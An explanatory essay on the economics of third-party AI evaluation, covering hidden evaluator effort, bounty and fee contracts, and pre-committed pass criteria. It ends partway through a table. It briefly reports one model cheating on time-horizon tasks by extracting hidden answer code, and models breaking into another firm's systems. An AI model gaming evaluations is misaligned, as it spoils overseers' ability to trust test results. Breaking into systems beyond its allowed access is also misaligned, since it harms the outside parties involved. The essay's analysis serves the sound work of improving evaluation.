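# Pre-committed pass criteria and evaluator effort in third-party AI evaluation

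## Why can a developer not tell a safe system from a short search?

In a third-party AI evaluation, a person or organisation outside the company that built an AI system tests it for failures. The company, or developer, usually arranges the evaluation before it releases the system. A failure is a behaviour or capability that counts against release under rules the developer and the outside evaluator have agreed, which could include giving usable help with a cyberattack or habitually lying to users. If the evaluator finds no failures, it gives the developer a clean report.

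A clean report may mean that the system is safe, or that the evaluator searched briefly, carelessly or in the wrong place. The developer cannot tell which, because it cannot observe how much work the evaluator did or how much care it took. Economists call this problem moral hazard, because the developer cannot pay for effort it does not see and the evaluator bears the whole burden of working harder. It might help if the developer fixed the pass criteria in advance and if someone told evaluators the status of their findings.

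### The people involved

*FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party evaluation by the developer's own staff, second-party evaluation by contracted outsiders, and third-party evaluation by independent researchers. By that standard, many evaluators whom the industry calls third parties are second parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), for instance, applies "third-party" to organisations that work under private contracts with the companies they assess.

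There are few such organisations. METR tests what AI systems can do on their own, Apollo Research focuses on deception, and SecureBio focuses on biological risks. Governments also run their own bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised safety evaluators together employ only a few hundred people full time.

Most of the theory starts by assuming that the developer hires and pays the evaluator. In practice, philanthropy pays part of the cost. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given it access and tokens (the units in which developers meter language model use). An unpaid evaluator has no fee to protect, but it still depends on the developer for access, and its effort is no easier to observe.

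The users, insurers, investors, regulators and other policymakers who rely on the report know less than the developer does. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published accounts often leave out the evaluator's methods and sometimes the evaluator's name, and that outsiders rarely see the contract. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text. METR understood that review as a check for confidential material and changed no conclusions because of it. It added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. An insurer reading such a report therefore shares the developer's doubt about how thoroughly the evaluator searched, and also can't tell whether the developer kept anything out of the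 report.

### Running a test suite and searching for failures

Evaluators do two rather different kinds of work, and effort matters differently in each.

In the first kind of evaluation, the evaluator runs a fixed set of tasks and records a score. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show in *Safety case template for frontier AI* how such a score can support a claim of safety. Their example is a claim that a system scored no higher than a "cybersecurity apprentice" on tasks about finding software vulnerabilities. The tasks stand in for the real ability, so the argument also needs evidence that they represent it well and that the evaluator tested properly.

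Evaluators' effort goes mostly into elicitation, which means drawing out everything the system can do. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists the steps involved: designing tests for the particular system, building the software through which the system acts, debugging, and rerunning failed tests. If an evaluator skips these steps, the system gets a low score, which makes it look safe.

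Carelessness can also raise a score. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in the working time of a skilled human) that a model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, it estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's published safety framework. So even with the tasks fixed, the result depended heavily on how well evaluators detected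 cheating and how they chose to score it.

In open-ended search, the evaluator has no task list and decides what to try, follows up whatever looks odd and combines small weaknesses into larger ones. Penetration testers work in much the same way when a company hires them to attack its own computer network. The AI version is usually called red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues note that its results depend on the evaluators' skill, and that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system can do. Poor effort distorts the score on a test suite, but in open-ended search it can leave a failure undiscovered, so a clean report from open-ended search is the hardest to interpret.

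### What a clean report is worth

A short calculation shows how much depends on the search. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that the system contains a failure, and let d be the probability that the search finds the failure if there is one. Suppose the evaluator never reports a failure that does not exist.

A clean report can then come about in two ways. There may be a failure that the search missed, with probability p(1 − d), or no failure at all, with probability 1 − p. Together these add up to 1 − pd. The probability that a failure remains after a clean report is the first divided by the total:

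p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose half of 1,000 systems contain a failure, so p = 0.5. A search with d = 0.75 finds 375 of the 500 failures and misses 125. The evaluator issues 625 clean reports, 125 of them for systems that contain a failure, so the probability that a system with a clean report contains a failure is 125/625, or 0.2. If the evaluator does nothing, d = 0 and all 1,000 systems get a clean report that reads the same as one issued after the search, but the probability of a failure is still 0.5.

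| Chance that the search finds an existing failure (d) | Chance of a remaining failure if p = 0.5 | Chance of a remaining failure if p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The risk falls slowly until the search catches most failures. When p is 0.5, a search that catches half of all failures lowers the risk only to one in three, and lowering it to one in twenty requires a search that catches about 95% of them.

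A developer usually does not know d. Suppose it thinks the thorough search (d = 0.75) and the empty one (d = 0) are equally likely. The formula then applies with the average, d = 0.375, and the probability that a failure remains after a clean report is about 0.38. The clean report also raises the probability that the search was empty from 0.5 to about 0.62, because an empty search always ends in a clean report, while the thorough one does so only 62.5% of the time.

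This arithmetic applies to any search for faults. The values of p and d in the example are invented, and real systems can have many failures, some much easier to find than others. Evaluators also sometimes overstate what a system can do. The developer can check a false alarm by repeating the steps that led to it, but has no steps to repeat for a failure that nobody reported.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research suggesting that tests of a system's outputs alone detect too few of its risks, which is a reason to think that d is often well below 1 even for a conscientious evaluator. The developer can allow for limited access because it knows what access it granted, but it has no similar way to allow for the evaluator's effort.

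### Why an invoice does not reveal effort

A developer can ask for a record of hours, but hours are only part of effort. Two evaluators who each bill forty hours may have done very different work. One runs familiar attacks from a public collection and notes that they failed. The other reads the system's answers closely, notices something strange in the ninth hour and spends the rest of the week on it. An invoice does not show an evaluator's care, skill or choice of what to investigate. That choice affects the results because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the space of possible inputs is too large for sampling to cover efficiently, so results are sensitive to the techniques an evaluator picks. The invoice also does not list the attacks the evaluator never thought of, and an evaluator who gives up early can still honestly bill for every hour worked.

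A developer can to some extent monitor an evaluator's work. Evaluators commonly reach the system through an interface that the developer runs, and Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that this could in principle let the developer see everything evaluators do. Logs of this activity would expose an evaluator who did nothing. They would be weaker evidence of quality, since someone would still have to judge whether the evaluator had left a better attack untried.

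Evaluators also have good reasons to keep their tests and methods private. If test questions reach the developer, they may end up in the training data of the next model, and a high score would then partly reflect memory. For this reason, OpenAI's model o3 was tested only on a "semi-private" set of questions from the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI, and the fully private set was not exposed to a company-run interface. Some tests also contain dangerous material, for example on cyberattacks. And a developer that knows the method or the metric can improve the score without improving the system. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, which fitted certain cars with software that recognised the official US emissions test from signs such as speed and steering-wheel position, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such software, because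 it usually knows when a test is under way and controls the system throughout.

Bucknall and colleagues also consider the case for sharing evaluators' methods. Public scrutiny would help to keep evaluators rigorous, and developers, who know their own systems best, could steer evaluators towards better tests. Anthropic reported in 2023 that, after seeing the final report of an audit by METR (then part of an organisation called ARC), it realised it could have helped the auditors find more had it known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that accrediting evaluators could supply some of the scrutiny, and that fuller information about the system could replace much of the steering, though evaluators would have to rediscover some things for themselves. Their position paper measures neither effect. Anthropic's account suggests that it learned how the auditors had worked only after the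 audit was over, and that secrecy can lead evaluators to miss things. A developer therefore cannot take an evaluator's wish for privacy as a sign of either laziness or diligence.

### How long evaluators get

Time with the system is easier to observe than care or skill, and evaluators often get little of it. Charnock and colleagues describe options ranging from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 business days. As of January 2026, they had found no public information showing that any company had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as the minimum appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Brundage and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience as evaluators, describe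 windows that rarely exceed a few weeks and often shrink to days. Evaluators lose some of that time when the developer's interface breaks down, limits the rate of queries or starts serving an updated model halfway through.

Evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses with existing tools, but they tend to lack time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat tests that went wrong.

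A newer arrangement places evaluators inside the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) record two cases so far in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. They had planned to spend two days there, but OpenAI agreed to further visits so they could settle open questions. Anthropic's chief executive has since promised outside reviewers ongoing access with no end date. Charnock and colleagues also describe an option between a fixed period and a permanent presence, in which evaluators continue until their work meets completion criteria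 set beforehand.

These periods cap an evaluator's effort but don't measure it. The January paper compares short and long windows by assuming constant staffing, so that more days mean more expert hours. That is reasonable for comparing access rules, but it leaves out the possibility that an evaluator has twenty days and uses only four of them well. A short window also gives the evaluator an innocent explanation for a thin search, and the developer who set the window is in a poor position to complain.

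### What the developer could change

Every evaluation that informs a release decision has a pass criterion, a rule that turns results into a pass or a fail. According to Brundage and colleagues, that rule often remains implicit. Advance commitment means binding oneself to a pass criterion before anyone sees results. In *DelegateEval* (2026), a proposal for evaluating platforms that run personal service agents, the organisers first calibrate the scoring and the reviewers' judgments. They then fix the scoring rules, acceptance criteria, budgets and handling of exceptions before formal testing begins. Such a plan becomes a commitment when the people who made it can no longer change it after a disappointing result.

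Feedback is information the evaluator receives, during or after the search, about its progress, its findings or the system. In their paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues mention a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. A message like that could reassure an evaluator that it had looked in the right places, but could just as easily persuade it that there was nothing left to find.

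This raises three questions: whether committing to a pass criterion in advance changes how long and how hard an evaluator searches, whether feedback does, and, given those answers, what contract would reward effort that the developer cannot see. Few people have tested any of this directly on AI evaluators, so much of the evidence has to come from contract theory and from experiments in which people look for rare faults in other settings.

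## How long does an evaluator search when nobody can watch?

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator a fixed bounty for a confirmed failure and nothing for a clean report. The evaluator cares only about money, and nobody can see whether it works on a given day. Economists can calculate how long such an evaluator will search, using a model first built for venture capital, where an investor funds an entrepreneur whose idea may turn out to be worthless. *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning* (Bergemann and Hege, 1997; journal version 1998) develops an early version of the model, and *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) uses a closely related one. Both papers model the search for a success rather than a fault, but the arithmetic is the same. The model assumes an idealised searcher, and the dollar figures in the example are hypothetical.

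### A search for one possible failure

The system contains one failure with probability p, and otherwise none. If the failure exists, the evaluator finds it at a rate of λ per day of searching, so λ = 0.1 means roughly a one in ten chance each day. Each day of searching costs the evaluator c, which includes salaries, computing and whatever its staff could have earned elsewhere. If the evaluator finds a failure and it is confirmed, the evaluator receives a bounty b and the search ends.

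Let p = 0.5, λ = 0.1, c = $1,000 and b = $50,000. On the first day, the evaluator has about a 5% chance of finding something (0.5 × 0.1). A day of searching is therefore worth $2,500 on average and costs $1,000, so the evaluator searches.

Each empty day makes a failure look less likely. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's belief that a failure exists after t days of fruitless work is

p_t = p e^(−λt) / (p e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

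This is the earlier formula for the risk that remains after a clean report, with a chance of detection d that grows with each day of work (d = 1 − e^(−λt)). The belief starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.38 after five days and 0.27 after ten. Expected earnings from one more day fall with it, from $2,500 to about $1,890 and then $1,340.

The evaluator stops when another day's expected earnings, λ × p_t × b, only just cover the cost c. The belief at that moment is the stopping belief:

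p* = c / (λb)

In the example p* is 1,000 / (0.1 × 50,000), or 0.2. Setting p_t equal to p* and solving for t gives the longest time the evaluator will search without finding anything:

T = (1/λ) ln[ (p / (1 − p)) × ((1 − p*) / p*) ]

This comes to 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 days. A search of that length has a 75% chance of finding a failure that exists, so a quarter of flawed systems get a clean report.

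After a clean report, the chance of a remaining failure is 0.2, the same as the stopping belief p*. This is true whenever the evaluator chooses its own stopping time, because it stops when its belief falls to p*. If p were 0.8, the evaluator would search for up to 27.7 days and the remaining risk would again be 0.2. If p were 0.1, already below p*, the evaluator would not search at all. Developers who think their system is probably safe therefore have to offer a larger bounty to get any search. Anything else that changes the evaluator's belief, such as news from the developer, also changes the search limit.

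Doubling the bounty to $100,000 halves the stopping belief to 0.1 and extends the search to 22 days. The evaluator then misses one flawed system in nine. Lowering the stopping belief to 0.05 takes a bounty of $200,000 and a search of up to 29.4 days. But with only five days of access, the evaluator would miss about 61% of flawed systems whether the bounty was $50,000 or $200,000.

The length of a search also depends on the evaluator's skill, but in an awkward way:

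| Bounty | Finding rate per day (λ) | Stopping belief (p*) | Search limit in days (T) | Share of flawed systems with a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8.1 | 2 in 3 |
| $50,000 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 13.9 | 1 in 4 |
| $50,000 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 1 in 9 |
| $50,000 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 7.4 | 1 in 19 |
| $100,000 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 22.0 | 1 in 9 |

Halac and colleagues explain that ability has two opposing effects on how long someone searches. A skilled searcher gets more out of each day, which is a reason to continue, but also learns more from each day that turns up nothing and so loses hope faster. In the table, a weak evaluator gives up after about eight days and a very good one after about seven. Their invoices would look nearly the same, although the weak evaluator misses two thirds of failures and the very good one about 5%.

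### What a flat fee does

Suppose the developer replaces the bounty with a flat fee of $20,000, payable whatever the report concludes. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model of hidden effort, in which the person doing the work always has one option that costs nothing and picks whichever option pays best after costs. Under a flat fee, work only reduces what the evaluator keeps, and twenty days of searching would use up the whole fee. A purely self-interested evaluator therefore does nothing and issues a clean report. A daily rate has the same defect if the developer cannot check what happened on the days it paid for.

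Real evaluators on flat fees do search, so they must care about something besides the fee. The model can include this as h, the value the evaluator itself places on finding a failure. The stopping belief becomes c / (λ(b + h)). An evaluator with no bounty and an h of $50,000 searches for up to 13.9 days, the same as the one that cares only about a $50,000 bounty. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, so in this model h would have to account for all of its effort.

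Concern about harm is one source of h, since many people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour presumably want to find it. Professional norms are another, since a tester may be unwilling to sign a report on work that nobody did. Both can motivate testers even when no one is checking.

An evaluator that misses a failure damages its reputation only if the failure later comes to light and people attribute the miss to a careless search.

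The hope of repeat business can increase effort or reduce it. A developer that wants to know about failures will rehire evaluators who find them, but one that mainly wants to release on schedule may prefer evaluators who don't. If the bounty is $50,000 but the evaluator expects a find to cost it $30,000 in lost future work, its net reward is $20,000. The stopping belief then rises to 0.5, and the evaluator in the example has no reason to start searching. The developer may not know this is happening, because it can't observe h any better than it can observe effort.

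### Why hidden search costs more than the work

If the developer could see the evaluator working, it could pay $1,000 for each day worked, up to 13.9 days. Some searches would end early with a find, so the average search would last 10.7 days and cost about $10,700. When effort is hidden, the $50,000 bounty produces the same search, but the developer pays it in 37.5% of cases, for an average cost of $18,750. The evaluator keeps the difference of about $8,100 as profit. The gap is much wider for the 22-day search, which costs about $15,400 when the work is visible and $44,400 when it is hidden.

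The developer might try to save money by setting each day's bounty just high enough to cover the expected cost of that day's work. The bounty would start at $20,000, when the belief is 0.5, and rise as the belief falls, reaching $50,000 at the end. An evaluator that worked every day would then break even on average.

But the evaluator would do better to rest first and work later. If it secretly does nothing until the last day, the developer assumes that it has been searching and found nothing, so the developer puts the chance of a failure at just over 0.2 and has raised the bounty to nearly $50,000. The evaluator knows that nobody has searched and still puts the chance at 0.5. The last day's work, which the developer values at about $1,000, is therefore worth roughly $2,400 to the evaluator.

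To stop this, the developer has to offer more at the start. If the failure exists, an evaluator that rests now still has about a 75% chance of collecting $50,000 later, after an average of $7,500 in work. That later chance is worth $30,000, and the evaluator gives it up by finding the failure today. The first day's bounty therefore has to be $50,000, to cover this $30,000 plus the $20,000 needed for the day's own cost. With no discounting (a dollar next month is worth as much as a dollar today), the bonus formula in Halac and colleagues also gives a constant bounty, set by the belief on the last day. With discounting, the bonus rises over time.

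Bergemann and Hege separate the extra payment into two parts. One makes up for the future earnings that a success cuts off. The other, which they call the learning rent, compensates the searcher for giving up the private optimism it would have kept by resting. Splitting the $30,000 in the same way gives about $8,100 for lost future earnings and $21,900 for the learning rent. Most of the first-day premium in this example therefore comes from the evaluator's control over what the developer learns.

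The premium also gives the developer a reason to settle for a shorter search. Suppose a discovered failure is worth $100,000 to the developer. Counting both sides' costs and benefits, the search should continue until the belief reaches 0.1, which takes 22 days. To get a search that long, the developer would have to offer a bounty of $100,000, the full value of the find. The developer does best with a $40,000 bounty, which produces an 11-day search that misses a third of failures.

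Bergemann and Hege (2005) similarly conclude in *The Financing of Innovation* that funding for research projects stops too early, whether or not the investor can observe what the entrepreneur does with the money. In the 2001 version, where the two sides renew their contract each period, funding stops when belief in the project falls to twice the level at which stopping would be efficient. This is because each period's expected return has to cover both the money the investor puts in and an equal amount that the entrepreneur could otherwise have pocketed. In an earlier paper on venture capital, they found that long-term contracts can extend the search, though not always to the efficient length.

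The 2001 version also reports, as a surprising result, that a project is worth less when the investor can see the entrepreneur's choices but cannot prove them in court than when the investor cannot see them at all. The entrepreneur bears the loss, because competition leaves investors just breaking even in both cases. When the entrepreneur wastes a period's money, an investor who sees this knows that nobody has learned anything, still thinks the project worth funding and cannot credibly refuse the next request. An investor who cannot see it grows more pessimistic after each payment and eventually stops, which limits what the entrepreneur can gain by stalling. The result depends on a long horizon and reverses when the deadline is short enough. An AI evaluation with a fixed release date may well have such a deadline, so this is not much of an argument against monitoring, but it does show that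 monitoring helps less when the developer cannot act on what it sees.

### When the extra cost disappears

Halac and colleagues show that a developer who knows the evaluator's ability need not overpay, even when effort is hidden, because it can in effect sell the evaluation. The evaluator pays a fee at the start and receives the full value of anything it finds. In the example, it would pay about $29,000 for the right to a $100,000 bounty, search for the efficient 22 days, and break even on average. The developer would get its $29,000 premium back.

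Few AI evaluators are likely to agree to this. In more than half of cases the evaluator would find nothing and lose the fee it paid to take part, on top of 22 days of unpaid work, for a total loss of about $51,000. Charities and government institutes are unlikely to take this risk, and having paid the fee would give an evaluator a strong motive to exaggerate what it found. Economists usually rule out payments from the worker to the employer, an assumption they call limited liability. Dütting and colleagues adopt it partly because it excludes trivial but unrealistic solutions. Limited liability also prevents a developer from billing the evaluator later for harm from a failure the evaluator missed. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026) describes a comparable problem in contracts for noisy experiments. The employer cannot charge the experimenter for launching a harmful product,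 so giving the experimenter a share of the product's value does not prevent wasteful experiments.

Even with an entry fee, the extra cost returns if evaluators know their own ability and the developer does not. A skilled evaluator can then profit by accepting terms meant for a weaker one, because it succeeds more often. Halac and colleagues find that the developer's best response is usually to offer the weaker evaluator a contract that ends earlier than is efficient, which makes that contract less attractive to the skilled one. The skilled evaluator's search still lasts the efficient length of time. Developers hiring from a small, young field probably face this problem, since few evaluators have long track records.

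### What the model leaves out

The model allows for only one failure. When a system has several, finding one doesn't end the search and may suggest that there are more. The evaluator can still decide when to stop by comparing the next day's likely earnings with its cost, but the formula for T no longer applies.

The model also assumes that the evaluator knows its finding rate, which real evaluators can only guess at. Suppose the rate is 0.19 per day for half of all failures and 0.01 for the other half. The average is still 0.1, but a 13.9-day search now misses about 47% of failures instead of 25%. The search quickly finds most of the easy half but few of the hard half, so an evaluator that relies on the average will be too confident in its clean report.

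The evaluator in the model decides each day only whether to work. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026) contrasts this with choosing what to work on, including how to explore new approaches, and treats that choice as a separate moral hazard problem. An evaluator can work hard for 13.9 days on attacks that were never likely to succeed. Whether a bounty can steer it towards better attacks depends on how the developer designs the payment.

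The model also assumes that the evaluator reports a failure as soon as it finds one. If the bounty rises quickly enough, the evaluator could gain by hiding the failure, resting and reporting it later. Halac and colleagues find that immediate reporting is still the best choice under the contracts they recommend, provided the searcher can prove its success. A constant bounty also gives the evaluator no gain from waiting. Under either arrangement, an evaluator that expects reporting a failure to lose it more in future business than the bounty is worth would do better never to report it.

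## Does fixing the pass criterion in advance make an evaluator search harder?

A bounty rewards the evaluator for finding a failure, whatever the developer does about it. Many evaluators also care what the developer does, because they may want it to hold back a dangerous system or may want a reputation for catching failures that mattered. For these evaluators, the pass criterion affects how much they value finding a failure, because it determines what the finding leads to.

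A developer makes three separate choices about a pass criterion: whether to commit to it before seeing any results, how strict to make it, and whether to tell the evaluator what it is. A stricter criterion fails a system on less evidence. A developer could commit to a lax criterion, announce a strict one and later abandon it, or keep its criterion in a sealed file until the evaluator's search is over. People often treat the three choices as one, as if committing to a criterion meant announcing a strict one.

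The arguments about how these choices affect effort come mostly from mathematical models of committees, judges and drug companies, so applying them to AI evaluators takes some care.

### Which evaluators a criterion can affect

A criterion changes effort only if the evaluator's pay, reputation or concern for the outcome depends on the verdict. A purely self-interested evaluator on a flat fee makes no effort under any criterion. An evaluator paid a bounty for any failure the developer can reproduce searches equally long whether or not that failure would block the release. *Brave New Data* (Zou, 2026) models an expert of this kind, who cares only about her wage and the effort she must exert, so the buyer's decision doesn't affect her incentives.

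The pass criterion affects an evaluator's pay if the contract rewards only failures that count against release. Its effect on evaluators motivated by reputation or concern about dangerous systems varies more. An unpaid evaluator that wants to keep dangerous systems off the market has a direct interest in the verdict. One that mainly wants to publish a striking result has much less interest in it, because it can publish even if the developer releases the system.

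An evaluator that hopes for repeat business may prefer to give a pass. If the criterion requires only a report that finds no problems, the evaluator can give one without doing any work, whether or not the criterion was fixed in advance.

### Findings that the developer can explain away

Suppose an unpaid evaluator values finding a failure at $50,000, but only if that stops the release. If the developer always stops the release when the evaluator finds a failure, the evaluator searches for up to 13.9 days, as in the earlier example, and misses a quarter of failures.

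Now suppose the developer has not committed to a pass criterion, and the evaluator expects it to explain away two finds in five. The developer might argue that the attack took unusual skill, or that a filter would have caught it in practice. A find is then worth $30,000 on average to the evaluator. The stopping belief rises from 0.2 to 0.33, the search limit falls to 6.9 days, and the evaluator misses half of all failures. If it expects the developer to explain away three finds in five, the evaluator doesn't start searching.

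A binding criterion that plainly covers the find would bring the evaluator's search back up to 13.9 days. This is the simplest reason to expect commitment to raise effort, and it applies even if the criterion isn't especially strict. But it applies only if the evaluator doubted that the developer would act on a find, since an evaluator that already trusted the developer to do so would search for 13.9 days with or without the criterion.

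The commitment also has to cover the scoring. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted cheating. If a criterion set a limit in hours but did not mention cheating, a developer could still choose the more convenient estimate afterwards.

Commitment can also make an evaluator search less widely. Suppose the criterion covers only cyberattacks, and during the search the evaluator notices that the system seems to be deceiving its users. A developer that hadn't committed to a criterion might have delayed the release over that. Under the committed criterion, deception can't change the verdict, so an evaluator that cares about the verdict has less reason to investigate it. The developer could add a clause covering "any other serious failure", but then it would have to decide afterwards what counts as serious, which brings back the original problem.

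### Rules stricter than the developer would want afterwards

A developer might go further and commit to a rule that it expects to regret. *A Theory of Conservatism* (Li, 2001) gives a reason for doing so. Li considers a group that chooses between two options using evidence its members collect privately. Collecting evidence takes effort from one member but benefits everyone, so the members collect too little. Li shows that the group can do better by committing to a "conservative" rule, under which it rejects the option it initially favours unless the evidence for that option is strong. The group will then sometimes have to reject that option even when the evidence leans slightly towards it.

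A simplified example shows why such a rule makes evidence more valuable. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a system is unsafe, and counts either mistake, releasing an unsafe system or holding back a safe one, as a loss of 10. If the developer releases the system without evidence, the evaluator's expected loss is 3, so a test that settled the question would be worth up to 3 to the evaluator. If the developer has committed to holding the system back until someone shows that it is safe, the expected loss without evidence is 7, so the test is worth up to 7 and the evaluator has more reason to run it.

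Li's argument applies best when several evaluators examine the same system, all care about the decision, and each is tempted to leave the hard work to the others. A single evaluator is in a similar position if it does the searching while the developer and the public get most of the benefit. The argument does not apply to an evaluator that only wants its fee. A rule that holds a system back until someone shows it is safe also gives an evaluator that wants a quick pass a reason to declare the system safe without testing. To prevent this, the developer would have to demand evidence that an evaluator could not produce without testing. *Decision-making in Committees* (Li and Suen, 2009) reviews the wider theory and describes excessive caution as only a partial remedy for weak incentives.

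Szalay (2005), in *The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options*, studies a single adviser, whose position is closer to that of a hired evaluator. The person relying on the advice can see neither how much effort the adviser put into investigating nor whether the investigation succeeded. The two agree about which action is best in each situation and disagree only about how much investigation is worthwhile, since the adviser does all the work and gets only part of the benefit.

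Szalay's example has three possible situations, each with its own best action. For an AI system, the actions could be full release, restricted release and no release, which are best with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8 respectively. Each party loses nothing if the action is right, 4 if it is one step off, and 16 if it is the opposite extreme.

An adviser who has not investigated will choose restricted release, with an expected loss of 3. Investigating removes that loss, so the adviser will investigate only if the effort amounts to less than 3. If the other party rules out restricted release in advance, an adviser who has not investigated must gamble on one of the extremes, with an expected loss of 7. An adviser who has investigated loses 1 on average, because the missing option would have been the right one a quarter of the time, so investigating is worth 6. When the effort is between 3 and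 4, both parties can gain from the ban, provided the adviser gets some compensation for the work. Between 4 and 6, the adviser would still investigate, but the ban's combined losses would exceed its benefits.

The ban works only if it is final. Once the adviser has found that restricted release is the right choice, both parties would like to allow it. If the adviser expects this from the start, investigating is worth 3 again. Szalay therefore limits the argument to settings where nobody can reconsider the rule, such as a court that cannot change the law for each trial. He also finds that limiting the adviser's options doesn't help if the adviser cares very little or a great deal about the decision. In the first case, the extra effort isn't worth what it takes to obtain, and in the second, the adviser needs no encouragement.

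The result also depends on restricted release being the option an adviser would choose without investigating. Suppose instead that the probabilities are 0.8 for a system that deserves full release and 0.1 for each of the others. An adviser who hasn't investigated now chooses full release, with an expected loss of 2, and investigating removes that loss, so it is worth 2. Removing restricted release leaves the uninformed adviser's expected loss unchanged but raises the informed adviser's from 0 to 0.4, so investigating is worth only 1.6. If a developer and an evaluator both start out thinking the system is probably safe, banning qualified verdicts would therefore reduce the evaluator's effort. They would need something closer to Li's rule, which makes release harder to reach without evidence.

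### What drug approval models add

A different group of models deals with drug companies, which pay for their own trials and want approval. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, use "evaluator" for the regulator that decides on approval, while the company does the searching. Everyone sees the trial results, which raise or lower the regulator's belief that the drug is good. The company continues until that belief reaches the approval standard or falls so low that further trials are no longer worth their cost. A higher approval standard makes the company give up sooner, because approval will cost more to reach.

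A regulator that has not committed to a standard tends to ask for too much evidence because it doesn't pay for the trials, and a company that expects this abandons more drugs early. If the regulator can commit in advance, it chooses a more lenient standard. Lowering the standard slightly does the regulator almost no harm, since the standard was already near the point that suited it best, and the regulator gains from the additional research. The company is better off too. This applies to drugs with middling prospects. The company won't research a drug with poor enough prospects under any standard, and the regulator approves one with good enough prospects at once. Henry and Ottaviani also find cases in which a regulator that counts the company's research costs should commit to a stricter standard, to discourage testing of unpromising drugs.

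Li's committee commits to more caution than it would want afterwards, while this regulator commits to less. The committee members want the right decision, so they work harder when ignorance would do more harm, whereas the company wants approval and works harder when it has a realistic chance of getting it. An evaluator that wants to expose dangerous systems wants a fail verdict, so the same reasoning suggests that it will work longer if it has a realistic chance of reaching one, and that a lax pass criterion would discourage it.

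The regulator can do better still with a standard that changes according to rules it fixed in advance. McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, studies a regulator that cannot pay the company, which bears higher costs than the regulator and favours approval. The regulator starts with a constant threshold. When results become so poor that the company is about to quit, it lowers the threshold just enough to keep the trials going. It doesn't raise the threshold again if the results recover, and lowers it further only when the evidence reaches a new low. At a certain point it lets the company quit. The longer trials produce more research but also lead to more mistaken approvals.

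If the company also knows more about the drug than the regulator does, the regulator may offer a fast track. A company that claims to be confident gets a low threshold at first, but if early results are poor, the threshold jumps to a higher level than before. A company that exaggerated its confidence is more likely to face the higher threshold, which helps to discourage exaggeration.

A developer could use the same idea in reverse by committing to accept weaker evidence of a failure the longer the evaluator searches. This might keep the evaluator from quitting, but it would presumably also lead to more mistaken fail verdicts. Neither paper studies this.

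Both models also depend on the research being visible to the regulator. Henry and Ottaviani note that the company could see its results privately and prove them later, but only if the regulator can observe how long the research lasted. McClellan suggests that regulators can require companies to register trials beforehand and verify the results. A developer often cannot observe an evaluator's work to a comparable degree. The models explain why a searcher would continue or quit, but they don't address how to stop one from only pretending to work.

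### A search of two rounds

A small example shows the two ways a known criterion can reduce effort. An evaluator can search for up to two rounds. Each round reduces its payoff by 1 and has a 0.4 chance of finding a failure that qualifies under the criterion. This chance stays the same whatever happens in the first round, so the evaluator does not grow more pessimistic, unlike in the earlier model. It learns the result of the first round before deciding whether to do the second. The evaluator gets a prize B if the system fails and nothing if it passes.

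Suppose one failure is enough for a fail verdict. If the evaluator finds no failure in the first round, a second is worthwhile when 0.4B is at least 1, so B must be at least 2.5. The same minimum applies to the first round. If the evaluator finds a failure in the first round, it has already secured its prize and stops. When B is at least 2.5, it therefore always does the first round and does the second 60% of the time, an average of 1.6 rounds.

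Now suppose the criterion requires two failures. If the first round turns up nothing, a fail verdict is out of reach and the evaluator gives up. If the first round succeeds, the second has a 0.4 chance of winning the prize. The evaluator starts only if

0.4 × (0.4B − 1) − 1 ≥ 0

which means that B must be at least 8.75. It always does the first round and does the second 40% of the time, so it works 1.4 rounds on average.

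| Failures required for a fail verdict | Smallest sufficient prize | Expected rounds | Expected payment | Chance of a fail verdict | Average number of failures found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
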